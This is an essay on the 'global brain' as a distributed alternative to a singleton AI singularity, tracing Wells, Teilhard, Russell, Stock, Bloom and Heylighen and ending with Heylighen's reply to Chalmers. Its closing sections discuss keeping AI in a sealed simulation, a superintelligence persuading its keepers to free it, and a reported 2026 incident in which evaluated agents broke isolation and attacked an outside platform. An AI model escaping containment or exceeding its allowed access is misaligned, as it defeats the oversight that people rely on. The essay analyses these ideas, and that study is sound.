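# The global brain as a distributed alternative to a singleton AI singularity

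## Early visions of humanity as a single mind

The global brain is the idea that the Earth's people, their computers and the networks connecting them form one information-processing system for the planet, and that this system is itself becoming intelligent. The idea is older than the internet. A novelist, a priest, a physicist and several biologists developed versions of it in different ways, under names such as world brain, noosphere, cybiont and Metaman. Its main theorist is Francis Heylighen, a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies.

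Most people who discuss superhuman intelligence assume that one AI system will come to outthink everybody. Heylighen instead expects superhuman intelligence to arise across the whole network, with people as working parts of it.

A *singularity* is a rapid rise to superhuman intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers describes it as happening when AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Heylighen uses the word for a transition beyond which nobody can extrapolate present trends.

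In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A sufficiently powerful AI would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

### A world encyclopaedia

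On 20 November 1936 the novelist H. G. Wells told an audience at the Royal Institution in London that the world had plenty of knowledge and hardly used it. *World Brain* (Wells, 1938) includes the lecture along with others from the following year. His main example was the peace conference of 1919. He thought the knowledge needed for a stable settlement probably existed, but it was scattered among people who had never put it together, and the statesmen at Versailles were unaware of what they lacked. When Franklin Roosevelt asked scholars for help during the Depression, he found that they had nothing ready for him.

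Wells's remedy was a World Encyclopaedia, an institution with permanent editorial boards and a standing correspondence with every university and research institute. Its editors would select and condense the best existing statements on each subject, rather than commission hurried new articles as older encyclopaedias had, and would revise the work continually. This central digest would supply the material for a standard set of perhaps twenty to forty volumes, from which textbooks would be written for a world of two billion educated people.

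Wells wanted human editors to unify knowledge, with machines in a smaller role. Microfilm, then new, could hold a facsimile of a rare book on an inch or so of film, which could be sent anywhere for a student to study on a projector at home. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) recounts that the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had imagined much the same in 1935, with a reader in an armchair calling up any passage on a personal screen.

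Wells seems to have been ambivalent about how centralized this brain should be. He distrusted rule by professors and dreaded "an improvised knowledge dictatorship". He wanted duplicates of a single record kept in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, so that no war could destroy it. But he also wanted "an intellectual authority sufficient to control and direct our collective life", and he expected the enterprise to become in effect a world monopoly.

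Wells's proposal is weakest in its assumption that better knowledge would lead to better action. He complained that politicians ignored the knowledge they already had, and a better encyclopaedia would not compel them to use it. He relied on schooling, and on the belief that most disagreements are about wording, since human brains are "very much of a pattern". Heylighen objects that thinkers of this type rely too heavily on rational planning and overlook both conflict and the difficulty of unifying something as changeable as the world's knowledge. Wikipedia supports his objection about planning, because volunteers built it without anything like Wells's directorate, and it comes close to the planetary memory Wells described. It has not brought about world peace, however, and Heylighen says it is still far from an active brain.

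### The noosphere

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, wanted to unify consciousness. He held that evolution has a direction, with matter growing more conscious as it grows more complex and its parts become more connected. In his view, the human brain was the furthest point so far, and the next step would take place between brains. He called the growing layer of shared thought and communication around the planet the *noosphere*, from the Greek word for mind, and expected it to close up into "a single thinking envelope". He believed this process would end in the Omega Point, a final union that he understood in religious terms.

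In a 1947 essay on how the noosphere forms, Teilhard pointed to radio, television and the first electronic computers as the beginnings of its physical equipment. But he thought that evolution, rather than these machines, drove its formation, and that evolution had tended this way from the start.

The Vatican kept Teilhard's main works out of print during his lifetime, and *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared only in 1955, after his death. Six years later the British immunologist Peter Medawar published an extremely hostile review of the English translation in the philosophical journal *Mind*. He wrote that Teilhard could escape the charge of dishonesty only because "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". Medawar's specific complaint was that Teilhard presented the book as science but used words such as energy and force as metaphors, then drew conclusions as if they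 had kept their physical meaning. The clearest example is "radial energy", which Teilhard said draws things towards greater complexity and consciousness, though no instrument measures it and no observation could count against it.

That seems right, and it rules out Teilhard's mechanism. His observation that people find it harder every year to think or act except collectively is less affected, because it can be true without radial energy. But without the mechanism, the observation no longer implies any particular outcome. Heylighen, who is far more sympathetic than Medawar, concedes that evolutionary theory gives "surprisingly little support" to the assumption of steady progress towards larger and more intelligent wholes.

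### From the macroscope to the cybiont

The French biologist and futurist Joël de Rosnay kept the scale of Teilhard's vision but dropped most of its theology. His book *Le macroscope* (1975) is named after an imaginary instrument for observing things too large and complicated to take in directly, such as an economy or an ecosystem. Using it means ignoring the details of a system's parts and following the flows of matter, energy and information among them.

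In *L'homme symbiotique* (1995), de Rosnay gave the name *cybiont*, from "cybernetics" and "biology", to what he saw as a planetary organism, part living and part mechanical, made up of people, their machines and the networks between them. He treated machines as part of the organism's tissue, whereas Wells had treated them as filing equipment. He thought the cybiont forms through an evolutionary process that repeats at each level, as units combine into larger units, which then combine in turn. The outcome, he thought, depended on humanity's relationship with the Earth. Humanity now lives on it rather like a parasite and would have to become a symbiont, a partner that benefits its host.

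De Rosnay's macroscope can hide conflict, a drawback his readers can easily miss. Anyone who looks only at flows between parts will find a system, whether or not the parts are trying to ruin one another. Heylighen remarks that people inside a society mostly see its quarrels, while photographs of the Earth from space bring out its coherence. That is true, but the quarrels are still there, and the photographs are taken from too far away to show them.

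### Russell's ten billion

The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell, a British writer with training in physics, psychology and computer science. He published his book in Britain as *The Awakening Earth* (1982), but it became better known as *The Global Brain*. Its argument is the most definite of the early visions and includes a specific number.

Russell noticed that new levels of organization seem to appear when about ten billion units come together. A simple living cell contains some ten billion atoms, and the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain that handles perception and thought, contains some ten billion nerve cells. Demographers expected the human population to level off at around ten billion, so if the pattern held, a new kind of mind would emerge. PCI's *The Global Brain*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of Russell's book by the group behind the musical *Peace Child*,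 reports that he treated the figure as approximate and thought the change might come at eight billion or not until eleven. The world's population passed eight billion in November 2022.

Russell's count of the atoms in a cell is too low. Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys clearly wanted his argument to work when they applied it to the internet in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network* (1995), but they admit in a footnote that his count leaves out the cell's water. In the bacterium *E. coli*, water adds 40 billion molecules, or 120 billion atoms, which brings the total to more than ten times Russell's figure. The animal cells that make up brains are commonly at least a thousand times larger than *E. coli*.

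The brain does not clearly support Russell's threshold of ten billion either. Heylighen points out that the whole brain is usually estimated to have about a hundred billion neurons, which would put humanity nowhere near the threshold. Russell's defenders can reply that only the cortex counts, and a careful count by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues in 2009 gives them some support, with about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cortex. But around 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that mainly coordinates movement. That is well past ten billion, yet a few people born without a cerebellum can still talk and reason. The roundworm *C. elegans* finds food, avoids danger and learns with only 302 neurons and fewer than a thousand cells in its body, so a new kind of organization evidently does not require ten billion units.

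Two rough matches remain, and each depends on choosing what to leave out. Heylighen fairly calls the argument a coarse analogy, though it may be even weaker than that.

Russell thought that, besides being numerous enough, the units had to differ from one another and be organized and connected. He had a second, better analogy for this. The current text of his chapter *Towards a Global Brain* describes how the brain of a human embryo grows in two phases. From the eighth week after conception, nerve cells multiply at an enormous rate for about five weeks. Then the multiplying slows and the cells begin to connect, until a single one may be linked to thousands of others. Russell suggests that humanity has been through its own burst of multiplication and has entered the connecting phase, as population growth slows and telecommunications spread.

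*The Global Brain and the Evolution of the WWW*, a mid-1990s version of Russell's chapter, cites an estimate by the computer consultant John McNulty that the world's telecommunications network of 1975 was no more complex than a pea-sized piece of brain. Data-processing capacity was doubling every two and a half years, and at that rate the network could match a whole brain by 2000. The arithmetic is roughly right, since ten doublings multiply the pea by about a thousand and a brain has the volume of a few thousand peas, which puts the crossing a little after 2000. If complex wiring were enough for consciousness, the network should have become conscious around then. The later text of the chapter omits the forecast.

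Russell had never thought that connecting several billion people would guarantee a global brain, just as ten billion neurons with trillions of connections do not guarantee consciousness. He thought a global brain also needed *synergy*, in which the parts of a system, by acting for themselves, also serve the whole. PCI gives his example of its absence, in which drivers hear a rumour of a fuel shortage, all fill up, and so cause the shortage. Russell attributed this behaviour to the "skin-encapsulated ego", the sense that oneself stops at one's own skin. He did not think that laws could cure it. He thought people had to experience themselves as part of a larger unity, and he recommended meditation and other spiritual disciplines to achieve this. Otherwise, Russell (2006) warns in *The Global Brain*, the web page for the book, humanity will become "a planetary cancer".

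The book diagnoses the problem better than it solves it. The fuel queue is a collective-action problem, and faster communication makes it worse by spreading the rumour faster. A change of heart would solve it only if it reached nearly everyone, because a modest number of unenlightened drivers can still empty the pumps, whereas rationing would work on those drivers too. PCI's summary, written by an admirer, calls the New Age half of the book less than convincing and notes that the awakening has not happened yet.

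Russell saw computers and cables as links between human minds. Mayer-Kress and Barczys later counted computers as active processors alongside people, so some of the "neurons" in their global brain were machines.

### Metaman and the bacteria

The American biologist Gregory Stock took this idea further in *Metaman* (1993), subtitled "the merging of humans and machines into a global superorganism". A superorganism is a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, so interdependent that biologists can describe the group itself as a living thing. Stock applied the description to human society as a whole. He argued that technology ties individuals together into systems that work like organs, so that the growth of railways and communication lines resembles the growth of arteries and nerves. In his account, trade and engineering create the superorganism, without a spiritual awakening or a magic number.

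Kenneth Haygood objected that Stock had picked the data that supported him. Books of this kind are very open to that charge, because a society does so many things that a patient writer can find one to match any organ, and organs without a match don't obviously count against the comparison. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who also held that society is an organism, was stricter. He extended the comparison to arteries and the division of labour, but not to the brain. Heylighen quotes him on the "cardinal difference" that consciousness is concentrated in one small part of an animal's body but spread through all the members of a society.

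The analogy has a political history too. Heylighen recalls the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who talked the plebeians out of revolt by telling them that hands should not rebel against the rest of the body. He also complains that none of the modern authors, including Stock, de Rosnay and Russell, had dealt with free riders, members who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing. This is a little unfair to Russell, whose example of drivers at the petrol pump is similar to free riding, but it is a serious gap in *Metaman*. Citizens and companies have much more to gain by cheating than the cells of a body, which mostly share the same genes.

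Howard Bloom's *Global Brain* (2000) dates the origin of the mass mind much earlier than other accounts do. Bloom argued that it began with bacteria some three and a half billion years ago, long before humans or the internet, and that computers are only its latest equipment. In his view, such a mind joins together a population of any sort by working as a group learning machine with five parts, which he illustrated with the physicist Eshel Ben-Jacob's studies of bacterial colonies.

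*Conformity enforcers*, such as a colony's shared genes and chemical signals, keep members alike enough to cooperate. *Diversity generators* produce members that behave differently, such as bacteria that leave for new territory when food runs low. *Inner judges* within each individual reward or punish it according to how well it is doing, so a bacterium in a barren spot weakens and may signal the others to keep away. *Resource shifters* send support to those that are succeeding. For example, a group of bacteria that finds food releases a chemical that attracts the rest. Finally, *intergroup tournaments* are contests between colonies, in which those that learn badly lose.

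This is a real mechanism, and the only one in this line of thought that a programmer could simulate. The colony tries several options at once and shifts members towards the ones that work. It is debatable whether that makes it a mind. Evolutionary biologists also dispute how much selection between groups has achieved, and the tournaments depend on it. The global case seems to add its own problem of scale, because a tournament needs at least two teams. If all of humanity is one learning machine, it has no rival, and tournaments can only take place among the factions inside it.

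### How would the whole think?

Although their vocabulary differs, these writers all place intelligence in the group, and none imagines a single machine that outgrows its makers. They all expect or hope for a larger whole than any that now exists. All except Wells, who wanted a budget and staff to build it, describe this whole as something that grows without a builder.

These early visions are much less clear about what the whole would do that its members cannot. A brain takes in a situation, chooses one response among many, acts, and adjusts when the response fails. Wells described the memory this requires but left the decisions to better-educated citizens. Teilhard and Russell described a state of unity rather than an ability to solve problems. Stock described the nerves but did not explain what passes along them. Bloom described trial and error, which is a substantial part of the process,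 but it is hard to see how it would produce a plan.

Mayer-Kress and Barczys asked what signs would show that a global brain was emerging. When a brain perceives something, large numbers of its neurons briefly fire in step, so they predicted short bursts of synchronized activity on the internet, though they conceded that it was unclear what "synchronous" would mean there. Their best example was the cracking of RSA-129, a 129-digit number that people had thought too hard to factor. Some 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries worked on it over the internet for eight months, and in 1994 they succeeded. The feat was impressive, but it is an awkward example of a global brain because the network supplied only labour. A few organizers had done whatever thinking was needed beforehand, when they chose the problem and the method and divided up the work, and the last stage ran on a single supercomputer.

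Heylighen puts an open question to Russell and Mayer-Kress in particular: "precisely how and why will a new level of organization emerge?" His own answer builds on the work of the computer scientist Valentin Turchin and starts with the problem of free riders.

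## The cybernetic theory of the global brain

Members of a group will cheat one another unless something keeps them in check. Turchin thought that evolution kept adding layers of control, and that these additions explained most of its big steps.

Turchin (1977), in *The Phenomenon of Science*, called such a step a *metasystem transition*. It starts with several systems of the same kind, S1 to Sn, which may differ slightly. A new mechanism, C, then begins to control what they do and how they multiply. C and the S systems now form one larger system, and several of these larger systems can later come under a controller of their own. Turchin accepted Darwin's account, in which nobody plans these changes. Variations arise by chance, and selection keeps the ones that survive.

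Principia Cybernetica, a website that Turchin helped found, gives an example from computing. A program controls a computer's operations. Fortran, an early programming language, added a third level of control, a program that translated human-readable text into the program the machine needed. The units under control also tend to multiply after a transition. For instance, once cells could cooperate, bodies grew to contain enormous numbers of them.

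Turchin described the history of life as a sequence of these transitions, which web3.lu's *Metasystem Transition* lists. Control of position is movement. Control of movement is irritability, or moving in response to a stimulus, and control of irritability is the reflex, in which nerves combine several stimuli before a muscle acts. Control of reflexes is association, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs. Control of association is thought, because people can recall and rearrange associations without a stimulus. Control of thought is culture, because language, custom and science influence which thoughts people pass on or drop.

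The last step, culture, differs from the earlier ones because its control is spread across everyone in the society rather than located in an identifiable part, such as the nerves that control a reflex. Heylighen's theory still depends on culture being a proper metasystem transition, since his global brain has no separate controller either.

In 1989 Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn started the Principia Cybernetica Project, and Heylighen soon joined them. They wanted to unify the sciences in one philosophy based on cybernetics and evolution, as Heylighen recalls in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson. They wrote the philosophy together as a web of linked pages, so the project was also a small trial of the kind of network they described.

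### Society as a living thing

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, applied Turchin's idea to humanity as a whole and addressed the problem of free riders. Ants in a colony cooperate because they are close relatives, but people in a large society are not. Trading favours works between people who will meet again, but most strangers in a city won't. Heylighen thought conformity was the most likely answer. Where helping others is the norm, neighbours make life difficult for anyone who breaks it, and groups with more cooperative norms do better than their rivals.

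Like Bloom's tournaments, that explanation works only if there are rivals, and humanity as a whole has none. Heylighen addresses this with the division of labour. A baker who only bakes depends on millers and farmers, and has to keep up with other bakers or lose customers. Specialists therefore keep adapting to one another, and the network grows tighter without outside competition. This explains fairly well why trade spreads, but less well why people would stop cheating, because, as he admits, markets bring mutual benefit only where people can rely on contracts or fair play.

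Heylighen had once been more cautious. A 1995 paper he wrote with the psychologist Donald Campbell concluded that humanity was not yet a superorganism, according to Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*. In 2007 he compared society to a sponge, whose cells can live together or alone, and said that what mattered was whether the comparison was useful.

Heylighen takes his test for life from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. They called this *autopoiesis*. It doesn't require reproduction, since childless people are alive. People and tools together produce more people and tools, so society seems to qualify, but only on a world scale, because every country imports some of what it needs. Maturana and Varela also required a living system to make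 its own boundary. Heylighen answers that the atmosphere and the Earth's crust can serve as society's boundary, just as a hermit crab uses a shell it didn't make. Maturana and Varela would not have agreed, and wanted to keep the term for biology. The rest of Heylighen's model works whether or not society is alive.

For the organs, he used the systems theorist James Grier Miller's list of the functions of any living system, from a cell to a society. Half of these functions handle matter and energy. Mines and oil wells take in raw material, refineries digest it, transport circulates it, warehouses store it as fat does in a body, and sewers and chimneys get rid of the waste. The other half handle information. Reporters and researchers sense what is going on, experts interpret it, libraries serve as memory, governments, markets and voters decide what to do, and executives and engineers carry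 out the decisions.

A fixed list partly answers the complaint against Stock, since a writer who must cover every item can't skip the organs that fit the analogy poorly. However, Heylighen did change the list by replacing Miller's functions for sending information out with one for carrying out decisions, and he conceded that society as a whole doesn't really need a skeleton.

The most useful part of the model is its account of how a system can regulate itself without a central controller. The psychologist William Powers had described behaviour as a loop in which an organism compares what it perceives with what it wants, acts to reduce the difference, and looks again. Heylighen found the same loop in the market. When bread is scarce, its price rises, so bakers make more and the price comes down. The price reflects the gap between supply and demand, and a small rise can set off a large response.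 No one has to decide how much bread is made in total, whereas Soviet planners, who tried to set production centrally, could never work out how many shoes people needed.

He didn't think markets could manage everything. They produce speculative bubbles and don't account for pollution, so he wanted governments to correct them from outside. He also thought central control had an advantage, because people can examine a separate controller and replace it. Voters, for example, can vote out a government but can't replace the world market. His global brain is therefore less purely distributed than his slogans suggest.

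### Falling friction

The driving force in this theory is the reduction of *friction*, meaning anything that slows or weakens the movement of goods, people and information. Competition rewards whoever does more with less, so friction keeps falling. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen estimated that a letter carried on horseback for a month transmitted information at about 0.03 bits per second. Fibre-optic cables carried billions of bits per second when he was writing.

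Low friction changes how people organize. A hospital used to employ its own cleaners because finding and supervising an outside firm was too much trouble. As this gets easier, a cleaning company can serve many hospitals, and each hospital checks only that the rooms are clean. Heylighen expected this to flatten hierarchies everywhere, as organizations came to deal with one another as equals.

Reduced friction also makes problems spread further. Heylighen pictured a row of billiard balls, each knocking into the next until friction stops the last one. On a smoother table, the chain runs longer. Similarly, a bad harvest in one country can now put people out of work in another, and diseases, computer viruses and stock-market panics spread faster. People then need to know about many more events far away, and need help making sense of them. Heylighen therefore expected a global brain to develop,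 because society is like a growing body that needs a better nervous system, and the internet is the obvious place for one.

This is a good argument for the need, but a need does not guarantee that anything will meet it. Heylighen was also too hopeful about how stable the system had already become. He suggested that better communication might explain the low inflation and steady growth of the "new economy". The paper came out in March 2007, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began within months, though he did also warn in the paper about runaway booms and busts.

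### How the forecasts have fared

Heylighen made specific forecasts and expected most to come true within ten to twenty years, by 2027 at the latest. He wrote that one failed forecast should prompt more thought, but that several "would be sufficient ground to abandon the model".

He expected an automated distribution network, with tunnels under densely populated cities carrying goods from warehouses to people's basements and taking the rubbish away. No city has built one. Online shopping grew much as he expected, and robots do a lot of the work in warehouses, but drivers still deliver most parcels by van.

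The computer immune system now partly exists. Many companies run security software that learns what normal activity looks like and disconnects machines that behave strangely. However, no single system protects the whole network, and these defences can harm the computers they protect, much as an autoimmune disease harms the body. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

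Of the developments Heylighen expected, a global consensus on values and standards has fared worst. He called the European Union the most successful attempt at integration across nations, but Britain left it in 2020. He cited the World Trade Organization as a sign of the growing importance of global institutions, but it has lacked a working appeals body since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments. His defenders could cite engineers' agreement on technical standards. They could also cite values that people everywhere share, such as health, honesty and friendship, but people already shared these in 2007, and sharing them doesn't settle what to do when they conflict.

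This is awkward by his own standard. His best forecast was that the web would learn from its users, and he and a colleague had already tested how it might do so.

### The charge of totalitarianism

Turchin warned that a crude version of his own comparison of society to a body could lead to the idea of "a fascist-type totalitarian state". He knew political repression firsthand. After he defended the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov, his institute demoted and then dismissed him, and he went on to chair the Moscow branch of Amnesty International. He still thought that the risk of people abusing a theory was no argument against its truth.

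Heylighen goes further and claims that integration makes people freer. His argument rests on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs at least as much variety in its responses as there is in what it controls. No central office can match the variety of a whole society, so a superorganism does best when it leaves most decisions to its members and encourages them to differ. Even ant colonies find more food when some ants wander off the trail. Shared rules do limit people, but he compares them to a traffic code, which takes away drivers' freedom to choose their side of the road but lets them get anywhere safely. He adds that organizations find it harder to dominate one another as they become more interdependent.

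This shows that a totalitarian superorganism would be clumsy, but not that it would fail. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years, and Heylighen says that less successful blocs come under pressure to change because they can see more successful ones. A worldwide order would have no other blocs to compare itself with. The fall in friction doesn't clearly favour freedom either, because it also makes surveillance easier. Heylighen accepts that it leads to mergers and sometimes to global monopolies, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that domination gets harder.

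### A web that learns from its readers

In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) proposed a way for the web to become better organized as people used it. Web authors made links by hand, and nothing corrected the bad ones. Brains organize themselves better, apparently because connections strengthen between nerve cells that are active at nearly the same time. Bollen and Heylighen treated pages as the cells and a reader's move from one page to another as the activity.

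Three rules adjusted the strength of links between pages. When a reader went from page A to page B, the link from A to B gained 1 point (*frequency*) and the link from B back to A gained 0.3 (*symmetry*). If the reader then went on to page C, the link from A to C gained 0.5 (*transitivity*). Each page showed its strongest links first.

Suppose all links start at about zero. One reader goes from *school* to *education* and then to *book*. A second reader starts at *school*, sees *book* on the list and goes straight there.

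| Link | After the first reader | After the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| school → education | 1 | 1 |
| education → book | 1 | 1 |
| school → book | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| education → school | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| book → education | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| book → school | 0 | 0.3 |

*Book* is now the top link from *school*, although the first reader never went directly from one to the other. The transitivity rule introduced the link, and the second reader confirmed it. The rules work like evolution in that transitivity and symmetry supply variations and readers select among them.

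Bollen and Heylighen tried this on a network of the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts. All the links began with small random strengths. Volunteers saw one word and a list of ten others, and picked the one they associated with it most strongly. This took them to that word's page, which had another list. The researchers ran the experiment twice in 1995, with more than 600 volunteers each time, and used the symmetry rule only in the second run. The average volunteer made about ten choices before losing interest.

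The network organized itself quickly. The list for *mind* began with *table*, *order*, *figure* and *party* at the start, and with *thought*, *idea*, *knowledge* and *view* after 4,200 choices across the network. The words also formed sensible groups, such as one for time and one for offices. Transitivity or symmetry had introduced at least 6 of the 20 strongest links before readers began to choose them, so the rules did more than tally readers' choices. The groups of words from the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, although Bollen and Heylighen warned that two runs were too few to prove that the outcome was stable.

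The experiment is attractive but modest. Visitors had instructions to pick the closest word, unlike people browsing the web. The network learned associations without anyone writing them down, which was the aim, but they were ones that any English speaker already has.

In the first run, the self-organizing network also drifted towards concentration. Popular words drew more visitors, which strengthened the links leading to them, until almost every path ended in the same cluster and the network learned very little about the words outside it. The designers had to intervene, and in the second run they eased the problem by adding symmetry, which created links that led back out of the cluster.

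Heylighen later described how a network like this might think. A program would activate the pages that matched a question and let the activation spread along the strongest links. In a prototype, *building*, *work* and *paper* together brought up *office*, much as intuition might. He acknowledged that choosing a sequence of actions, a brain's main function, was the hardest part to implement on the network.

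To use the rules across the whole web, servers would have had to share which pages a reader had come from. Browser makers have since limited the information a site receives about the previous page, to protect privacy. Heylighen was right that the web would learn from its users, but he seems to have misjudged who would own what it learned. Most of that learning has happened inside companies such as Google and Amazon, which record what people choose and keep the results for themselves.

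### The Global Brain Institute and the return to Eden

The Global Brain Institute opened at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in January 2012 with Heylighen as its director. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019) describes the institute's aim as a scientific understanding of the growing connections between people, software and machines.

Its central model was *challenge propagation*. Athabasca University's page *challenge propagation* quotes Heylighen's definition of a challenge as "a phenomenon that invites action from an agent". The definition covers opportunities as well as problems, and an agent can be a person, a firm or a program. Agents deal with what they can and pass on the rest. For instance, a driver who notices a crack in a bridge can't mend it but can tell the council, which sends an engineer, who orders the steel. The model covers both of Heylighen's earlier mechanisms,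 prices and links, because both are ways of passing a challenge to someone who can act on it.

Simulations that grew out of this work modelled independent programs exchanging things without a central marketplace. They made the mechanism more definite, but a simulated market is still far from a global brain that solves problems its most intelligent members can't. Other members of the institute were less interested in a single brain. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagined people and machines with many different outlooks forming loose coalitions and cooperating only when they chose to.

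Heylighen now writes about similar mechanisms for what he calls the Noosphere Lab. In *Collective Thinking*, he returns to ants, whose scent trails act as an external memory for the colony, and compares the trails to the articles that scientists publish for others to extend or correct.

His boldest claims are in *Return to Eden?* (2013), and the P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* includes his abstract. He expected the global brain to acquire practical versions of four divine attributes within a few decades:

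- omniscience: knowing everything needed to solve our problems
- omnipresence: being available anywhere at any time
- omnipotence: providing any product or service at negligible cost
- omnibenevolence: aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number

A sympathetic summary by HuffPost (2014) lists the technologies that were supposed to bring this about. Omniscience would come from AI, online courses and a web that computers could interpret, omnipresence from wearable computers and sensors in everything, and omnipotence from robots and 3D printers. Omniscience has come closest, because an AI assistant can now attempt an answer to almost any question. An omnipresent network would immediately notice any disturbance, "a fire, a murder, a transportation disaster". The summary presents this as a benefit, but the network would have to watch everyone to notice every murder.

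HuffPost concedes that omnibenevolence is the hardest attribute to justify. The case for it is that richer, better-educated and better-connected people tend to be less violent. That may be a reason to expect nicer people, but it doesn't show that the network connecting them would aim at anybody's happiness, since a network that learns from what people click on will get better at producing clicks.

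The abstract also lists four main dangers in the transition to a global brain. In a tightly connected world, one failure could set off many others. What Heylighen calls "psychological parasites" could spread from person to person and leave their hosts unable to tell what is real. People who lived too passively and unnaturally could lose skills they now have, and changes that came too fast could provoke a conservative backlash. Heylighen's suggested precautions include a "global immune system." All four dangers look more plausible now than they did in 2013. It is odd, though, for a theorist of freedom to list the backlash as a side effect, since people who object to the global brain may simply not want it. The proposed immune system is also worrying because it could be used against people who disagree.

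### Goertzel's engineered mind

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, founded the Global Brain Group with Heylighen in 1996 for researchers to discuss the idea. Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* names Goertzel, Heylighen and Bollen as apparently the first researchers to propose concrete methods for building a global brain, though Heylighen contributed to the site.

Heylighen and Goertzel disagreed about the role of artificial intelligence in the global brain. Heylighen thought that a more intelligent network "does not even require sophisticated artificial intelligence programs", because good rules for linking would bring out the intelligence of its users. In *Creating Internet Intelligence* (2002), Goertzel wanted to engineer an artificial mind, run it across many computers and give it a central role in the global brain. His company Webmind had tried to build such a mind and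 collapsed in 2001.

Goertzel's position has held up better. The systems that can now answer almost any question are engineered AI models, and no set of linking rules has produced anything like them. But these models learned from text written by millions of people, so Heylighen can still argue that the network contributed to their abilities.

Goertzel is closer to Heylighen on who should control AI. Goertzel (2015) disputed Bostrom's case for tight control of advanced AI, which might leave its development to a small group of government-approved researchers. In 2017 he helped launch SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs with different owners can buy services from one another. He argues that advanced AI will be safer if no single company or government controls it, although he has also proposed an "AI Nanny" to watch over humanity.

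But distributing the ownership of AI doesn't necessarily distribute its decision-making, since one very capable model could run on thousands of computers with thousands of owners and still act as a single agent. Goertzel's marketplace is a global brain in Heylighen's sense only if its programs and people perform better together than the best program would alone.

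## Heylighen and Chalmers on whether an isolated AI could become superhuman

Heylighen doubted that any program could become superhuman on its own. He made the case most fully in a 2012 reply to David Chalmers's argument for a singularity.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the idea into steps, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong. By AI he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

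1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

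Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on "extendible methods", his term for methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't one, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

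The third premise depends on the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the first AI+ is δ times as intelligent as its creator, and every later generation improves on the last by at least the same factor. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ. If δ is 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent each time, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the total increase never reaches 22 per cent.

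Chalmers called diminishing returns of this sort perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He still found the thesis plausible, because small differences between designers seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was Alan Turing, who came up with the computer, while the average person has come up with nothing comparable. The example is weak against Heylighen, who could reply that Turing had teachers, colleagues and a library.

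### The brain in the vat

To keep such a process safe, Chalmers suggested developing the first systems in a simulated world from which they could not act directly on ours, and letting them out only if they turned out to be benign. He admitted that no such world could be leakproof, because anyone who watches it lets information out, and a superintelligence that wanted to leave would find a way to persuade its keepers to release it. He therefore advised keeping information about humans out of the simulation as well, at least in the early stages.

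This sealed world is the vat in the title of Heylighen's *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). Heylighen argues that intelligence is "rooted in a high-bandwidth, sensory-motor interaction with the outside world", and that a sealed system would therefore never become intelligent enough to need containment.

Heylighen's claim about isolated AI may be true, but it doesn't address most of Chalmers's argument, because none of the premises mentions isolation. Chalmers added isolation as a precaution. He even agreed that an intelligence explosion inside a virtual world might be limited by the power of the computer running it, and he thought this might not be a bad thing. If Heylighen is right, engineers lose a safety measure, but the argument that AI++ could arise without isolation is unaffected.

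In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation reached and attacked an outside platform. The independent evaluator METR reported on the incident in August, and OpenAI has published its own findings. It supports Chalmers's doubts about confinement. It doesn't refute Heylighen, because the agents had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tried to isolate them, so they were never brains in a vat in his sense.

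### Intelligence without a body

Heylighen's main premise comes from *embodied cognition*, the view that intelligence depends on a body's constant exchange with its surroundings. Someone catching a ball runs, watches and corrects instead of working out the ball's whole path in advance. This is the same loop of perceiving and acting that Heylighen had found in the price of bread. In his *Introduction* to the journal issue that carried Heylighen's paper, Awret (2012) adds that Heylighen didn't believe a simulation could replace senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years.

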